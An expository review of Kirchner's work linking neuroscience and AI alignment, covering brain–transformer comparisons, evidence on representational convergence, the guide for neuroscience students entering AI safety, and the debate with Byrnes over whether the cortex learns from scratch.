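*Serendipitous connections* makes a more specific comparison between brains and artificial networks. The brain identifies objects using the ventral stream, a pathway from the primary visual cortex to the temporal lobe. In the usual simplified account, each stage combines features from the previous one, going from edges to shapes and then to objects and faces. Kirchner lists several findings that don't fit this account. About 35% of the cells that carry signals out of the eye already encode edges, yet the cortex seems to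 work them out again, and some cells late in the pathway still encode only edges. Layer 5 of the cortex, supposedly an output layer, also receives the same raw input as layer 4, the input layer.

Kirchner suggests that the ventral stream may work more like the residual stream of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Each layer of a transformer reads from a running total and adds its own result to it, so later layers can still use what earlier ones computed. In such a brain, simple features would remain available alongside complex ones, and raw input to layer 5 would make sense. Kirchner predicts that layer 5 will represent simple features, such as edges, all along the pathway when a task requires them.

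They do not think the cortex is a transformer, and they admit that many puzzles remain. One is that every layer of a transformer adds to the same list of numbers, whereas each visual area has its own neurons, so the brain would need connections that carry the earlier signals forward and combine them with the new ones.

The comparison is mainly about how information travels, so even if it is right, brains and transformers could still learn different concepts. The essay does mention that some cells that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. *Serendipitous connections* takes this as evidence that the brain represents complex concepts with combinations of cells. If so, a theory of what one neuron learns covers only part of how a brain represents a tree.

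### Recent evidence on convergence

Since the Hebbian posts, much of the debate has moved to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow and improve, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. They mentioned brains only in passing. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis implies that if brains share the same representation, models should match brain activity better when they are larger, learn more tasks, or handle more than one kind of data.

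*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence among networks, and even with the human brain, "overwhelming," but says researchers disagree about what the representations are converging to. It also notes that the similarity between two networks depends partly on the data used to compare them. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) recovers a shared space directly from brain recordings, without using an artificial network as the standard. This is closer to Nellessen and Kirchner's original observation that people's mental maps resemble one another.

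In the main challenge to the evidence, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues argue that some similarity scores rise with network size for reasons unrelated to convergence. For example, researchers often compare many pairs of layers and report the best match, and larger networks offer more chances of a good match by luck. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues measured how high the scores would be if they scrambled the correspondence between the two networks' items. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared after this correction. Larger networks still agreed more about which items are closest together, but not about how far apart they are.

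Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the growth in overall similarity, because of how it treats the best match across layers. They consider overall convergence an open question, but say that agreement about neighbors is among the weaker forms of agreement, while the Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest. On the brain side, *The Platonic Brain* (November 2026) compares networks for analyzing EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp) with each other and with vision and language models.

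Some convergence therefore looks real, although its extent is unclear. It gives only limited support to Wentworth's hypothesis, which is about widely different minds, because the networks in these comparisons mostly learn from photographs, text and recordings that people chose to make. A close match with the human brain would also not be enough to solve the pointers problem, because the network could make the same mistakes a person does, such as classifying the papier-mâché tree as real.

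## What Kirchner thinks brain science can offer alignment

Kirchner has suggested that brain science could contribute more than shared concepts to alignment. Earlier in 2022, Nellessen and Kirchner wrote a guide to AI safety for students of cognitive science and neuroscience, whom they call brain enthusiasts. They concluded that it mostly makes sense for these students to join the field. But they weren't sure what the students should do there, so they gave two sets of advice.

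They began by looking at who was already in the field. They counted each researcher's posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment, and noted the subject of that person's most recent degree. Almost all the researchers had a background in computer science, physics or mathematics. The exceptions were Abram Demski, Richard Ngo, Daniel Kokotajlo and a few researchers who had taken up brain-related topics.

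A person's latest degree is a crude measure of their background. One commenter with a computer science degree had worked in a cognitive science laboratory at Stanford, and was offered a change of entry to computational cognitive science. The count also can't explain the pattern, which may exist because the work requires technical training or because the first researchers had such training and attracted others like themselves. Nellessen and Kirchner based a pessimistic case on the first explanation and an optimistic one on the second.

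### The pessimistic and optimistic cases

In the pessimistic case, AI safety is mostly a theoretical and technical problem, so the field already has roughly the right people. Neuroscience findings come with "endless caveats" and are unlikely to apply to superhuman minds. Developers have no reason to make AI more like a brain, and people understand the brain even less well than they understand AI safety. A newcomer therefore needs solid programming skills and at least basic mathematics. Knowledge of the brain can occasionally help if the newcomer can explain it in technical terms.

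In the optimistic case, the field needs more experiments and observation. A newcomer should learn some programming but not spend too long on it, because their advantage lies elsewhere. They could ask a language model pointed questions, or study people with amnesia to learn about myopia in AI systems, which means considering only the near future. Nellessen and Kirchner admit that easy gains are usually a bad sign, because someone should already have taken them, but they suggest that AI safety may be an exception. Their count gives this some support, since it shows that few people with this training had looked.

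Kirchner thought it very unlikely that the brain is useless for alignment, or that it is all anyone needs. They settled on the view that a field benefits from varied backgrounds. This is a modest claim, and it would equally support recruiting people from other fields, such as anthropology.

### The proposed uses

Their most concrete suggestion concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Neuroscientists have methods for analyzing recordings from many cells at once, and Nellessen and Kirchner name three that might transfer. Nonnegative matrix factorization breaks a record of activity into a few patterns that add up to it. Granger causality tests whether past values of one signal help predict another. Seed-point correlation maps how strongly activity at one chosen location correlates with activity elsewhere.

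Neuroscientists need such methods partly because they can usually record only a small share of a brain's cells and control even fewer. A researcher with full access to an artificial network can read and change any value in it. For many questions, changing a value and watching the result will be more informative than Granger causality, which can't rule out a hidden common cause.

A commenter on the guide proposed another set of tools, which measure information that groups of neurons carry jointly and that no pair of them reveals. One of the guide's two authors replied that such methods might even work better in artificial networks, which are less noisy and easier to control. But in 2022, the author added, few researchers could access the weights and activity of a model as large as GPT-3, and storing and processing them took powerful hardware. The author suggested that developers could offer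 researchers structured access, although this might also speed up work on making AI more capable. Developers have since released the weights of many large models, for which hardware is now the bigger obstacle, but the most capable models remain closed.

The usual way for an AI system to learn human values is to infer them from people's choices. Nellessen and Kirchner think this probably misses something and that experiments in neuroscience and psychology could help fill the gap. Their proposal addresses a real problem, since people often choose things they later regret, but it is hard to assess because they don't give an example of a finding that would change how anyone trains a system.

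Forecasters could also use the brain's computing capacity as a reference point for estimating when AI might match human abilities. Such estimates give some indication of how much hardware the brain's own methods would need, but an artificial system might use better or worse ones. The guide's remaining suggestions include studying how easily people can be manipulated and looking for features that brains and advanced AI might both develop, such as a division into specialized modules.

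Finally, Nellessen and Kirchner recommend Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad human-level abilities that works on principles similar to the brain's. Byrnes proposes that developers could make such a system safe by carefully designing and monitoring its motivations, or by working out how human social instincts operate and building something similar. Kirchner had already argued with Byrnes at length about the neuroscience behind this work.

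### Byrnes's hypothesis

Byrnes, a physicist by training, set out the hypothesis in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022). A part of the brain learns from scratch if its signals are initially no more useful to the animal than chance and become useful only through learning during the animal's lifetime. Byrnes claims that the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a group of structures deep in the brain) learn from scratch, while the brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth. When Kirchner first commented, Byrnes estimated that 96% of the brain by volume learns from scratch, but he has since removed some regions and now says more than 90%.

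Under the hypothesis, genes can still specify a lot, including the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and how quickly each region learns. The learning also doesn't have to come from the outside world. In Byrnes's invented example, a bird is born able to judge whether a song is good but not to sing one, so it practices until it judges its own song to be good.

Byrnes cares about this because it affects how developers can motivate an AI. Suppose they want an AI to try to cure Alzheimer's disease. If the AI has learned all its concepts from scratch, the concept of curing Alzheimer's is somewhere in a huge mass of unlabeled data, and early in training it may not exist yet, so a programmer can't simply write code that makes the AI want it. Evolution had a similar problem, because a genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent "having many descendants." This is close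 to the pointers problem that Nellessen and Kirchner later tried to address with Hebbian learning.

### Kirchner's objections

Kirchner asked why evolution would not give the cortex a head start. Edges have been part of the visual world for as long as there have been eyes, so an animal would benefit from a cortex that already recognized them.

Byrnes replied that some of the brain's wiring may make this impossible. In several regions, large numbers of tiny neurons called granule cells each mix a different combination of incoming signals. If each cell gets a random combination, the genes can't specify what its signal means, so the neurons that receive the signal have to learn it. Byrnes believes this happens in layer 4, an input layer in many areas of the cortex.

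Kirchner accepted the argument for the cerebellum, which they said was outside their expertise, but gave three reasons to doubt it for the cortex. The first was that the cortex contains regular maps, in which neighboring cells respond to similar things. Even if a neuron above layer 4 connects at random to cells in a small patch of that layer, it will receive similar signals whichever cells it connects to, and evolution could exploit this.

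They also pointed out that the wiring between these layers isn't random. Connections from layer 4 go to particular parts of the receiving dendrite, and nearby synapses tend to be active together, as Kirchner knew from their own research. They anticipated the reply that learning might have produced this order, and noted that when experimenters sew an animal's eyelids shut before it can see, neurons in its visual cortex still respond most strongly to edges at particular angles.

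Byrnes asked whether this would be true without retinal waves. Kirchner answered that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as much as being born without eyes. In one strain of mutant mice, the waves still occur but are less coordinated, and the mice have abnormal receptive fields and fail to track moving stripes.

That answer supports Byrnes's position more than Kirchner's. The eyelid experiments show that the cortex can develop without vision, but the results on retinal waves suggest that it still needs patterned activity. A learning rule could use that activity as practice data, and Byrnes now says much the same in a footnote. Kirchner's ferret model also relies on the waves, but its synapses have orientation preferences from the start, so it doesn't show that those preferences are learned.

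### Built-in knowledge and the starting point

Kirchner also claimed that learning from scratch was computationally intractable. Byrnes answered that he had trained a randomly initialized image network on his laptop. Kirchner then narrowed the claim, saying that an animal doesn't have enough time to learn everything it needs to without a head start.

They noted that Byrnes's example was a convolutional network, which has a built-in bias towards patterns among neighboring pixels. Engineers adopted the design because networks without that bias learned images poorly. Byrnes did not dispute this. The bias is in the network's architecture, and the weights still start out random, so in his terms the network learns from scratch.

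Kirchner agreed that the two ideas were compatible but questioned how useful the distinction was. In principle, a learning rule could begin by setting every weight to its adult value. Almost everything the brain knew would then be innate, even though the weights started out random. The example is extreme, but it shows a weakness in the hypothesis. The more the genes can put into the learning rule and the architecture, the less it matters that the weights started out random.

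Kirchner's most basic objection was that a growing brain has no obvious starting point. An engineer sets a network's initial weights before training begins, but in a brain, activity is already changing existing connections while neurons are still migrating and forming new ones. Kirchner asked whether the brain counts as initialized when the first synapses form, when it has pruned the surplus ones, at birth, or "after college graduation."

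Byrnes replied by asking whether a future program that does the same useful computations as the cortex, for the same reasons, could be one that learns from scratch. This avoids the problem of timing, because the program has a definite start even if the brain doesn't. Kirchner answered, "I think I'm on board with your argument," and agreed that such a program could end up functionally very similar to the brain. Kirchner didn't think the program would strictly need what evolution had put into the cortex, though it might take longer to train without it.

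Kirchner added that some features of the cortex are probably evolutionary quirks that no program would learn from the environment alone, although these may not matter much. They also still expected the design of such a program to include a lot of information from the genes, and weren't convinced that the brain keeps all of it out of the initial weights. And they thought Byrnes had skipped the step of proposing a specific system and showing that it could learn what people learn.

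As Kirchner suspected, very little of this disagreement affects Byrnes's argument about safety. Even if genes prepare the cortex to recognize edges, researchers would still not know where to find the concept of curing Alzheimer's. The caveat about quirks could matter more, because if some human values depend on quirks of the cortex, a program could match the cortex's useful computations without sharing those values. Byrnes looks for the origin of social instincts mainly in the brainstem and hypothalamus, so he would need to show that those regions account for enough of what people value.

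### The debate since then

In November 2024, Patrick Mineault and colleagues published *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap that treated several of the guide's suggestions as full research programs. Its proposals included applying neuroscience methods to interpretability, training AI systems on brain recordings and copying aspects of the brain's architecture.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also supports Byrnes's framework, praising his division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem as a "remarkable synthesis." The essay's author had proposed in 2016 that evolution equips the brain with many specific cost functions, which determine what different parts of the cortex learn. On this view, neuroscience could help alignment most by explaining how a brain trains itself to want things.

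Byrnes revised his series in January 2026. According to a summary on the page for *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he now gives priority to designing reward functions, the signals that tell a system how well it is doing, and to studying human social instincts. In the same revision, he warned against relying on interpretability, the guide's most concrete proposal. Some of what a brain-like AGI learned might be hard to describe, like the instincts of a charismatic salesperson. Even if researchers deciphered one item, they would have millions more to examine, and the system would keep changing as it ran. A company that paused to check might also lose to one that didn't. Byrnes still supports interpretability as one part of a plan.

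He also wishes people would stop trying to discover the details of the brain's learning algorithms, because those details would do much more to make AI powerful than to make it safe. A commenter objected that it would be valuable to know even roughly whether the brain uses something like gradient descent, because this bears on whether artificial networks could develop humanlike motivations. Byrnes replied that once anyone knows the details, many groups will be close to building dangerous systems, so there is plenty of other safety work to do first. However, the commenter wanted only a rough answer, which might carry less of that risk.

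Copying the brain would matter less if artificial networks came to resemble people anyway, as the research on convergence partly suggests. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares 27 vision networks with human judgments of how similar 1,854 objects are. The method tries to match each object in the human data to the same object in a network, using only the pattern of similarities among the objects and not their names. In one example the paper presents as a success, it correctly matched 26.2% of the objects for a network trained on captioned images. That is about 486 objects, while random pairing would average one. This is strong evidence of shared structure, although the method failed to match nearly three quarters of the objects.

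Events have partly supported both of the guide's cases. The optimistic case was for more empirical research, and according to a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, more staff at technical safety organizations now work on empirical topics, such as aligning language models and making them harder to misuse, than on any other area. But much of this work requires the programming and machine-learning skills recommended in the pessimistic case. The pessimistic case was also right that developers would have little reason to copy the brain, as the leading systems are still language models. If language models remain dominant, Byrnes's program will matter mainly for its general lessons about learning and reward.

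### What carried over into Kirchner's alignment work

The clearest overlap between Kirchner's two fields is a way of mapping research papers. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) used a language model to turn each article's title and opening text into 768 numbers, which would be similar for articles on similar subjects. They then compressed these into two dimensions to draw a map, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the articles into five groups, which they labeled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. They acknowledged that the choice of five was partly subjective. None of the groups is specifically about the brain, though Byrnes had the second-highest number of articles in value alignment.

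The team noticed that the number of alignment preprints seemed to collapse after 2019 and suspected that their collection had gaps. They trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the non-alignment papers they cited. Given one of each, it ranked the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. When the team used it to search for papers they had missed, the apparent collapse disappeared. According to *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the team collected the dataset as part of the AI Safety Camp and made it public. The guide's count of Forum authors probably used the same data.

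In *A Brief Excursion Into Molecular Neuroscience*, Kirchner used a similar map of neuroscience preprints. They colored each paper by how closely its text matched a keyword, and found that BDNF matched papers in almost every region. They took this as a sign that the interest in BDNF had some substance, since it was unlikely that researchers in so many subfields were all doing shoddy work on it. Kirchner says the map came from "a previous project" but not whether that project came before the alignment study, so it is unclear which field they brought the technique from. The technique comes from machine learning and involves no theory of the brain.

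Kirchner's neuroscience background may be reflected in their June 2025 remarks about an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist. The essay treats an AI assistant as a character played by a network that originally learned to predict text. Kirchner thought this underestimated post-training, the later stage in which developers shape the network's behavior. They argued that with enough reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, post-training "actually creates new circuitry" and does more than strengthen or weaken what was already there. As evidence, they said that when someone asks an assistant about restaurants in San Francisco's Mission district, interpretability reveals a circuit about restaurants and the Mission, with no sign of a network predicting what an assistant would say. They didn't cite a specific experiment for this.

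The remark resembles Kirchner's earlier point that brains learn by adding and removing connections as well as by adjusting them. But ordinary post-training only changes the weights of a transformer's existing connections, so "new circuitry" has to mean a new function built from the same parts. Kirchner doesn't mention the brain here, and the argument doesn't require any knowledge of neuroscience.

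A month later, Kirchner (2025), in *Making of IAN v2*, described building a personal assistant that would act on their own values, a goal they placed within "the domain of my day job." They gave it their notes, journals, and instructions suited to their situation, then accepted or rejected the edits it proposed. Nellessen and Kirchner had once hoped that neuroscience would reveal values that people's choices don't. For this project, Kirchner relied on their own writing and choices, and brain research came up only as a topic in the notes. However, this was a vacation project, and Kirchner says in a footnote that they can't write about the secrets of their job, so it is weak evidence about the methods they use at work.
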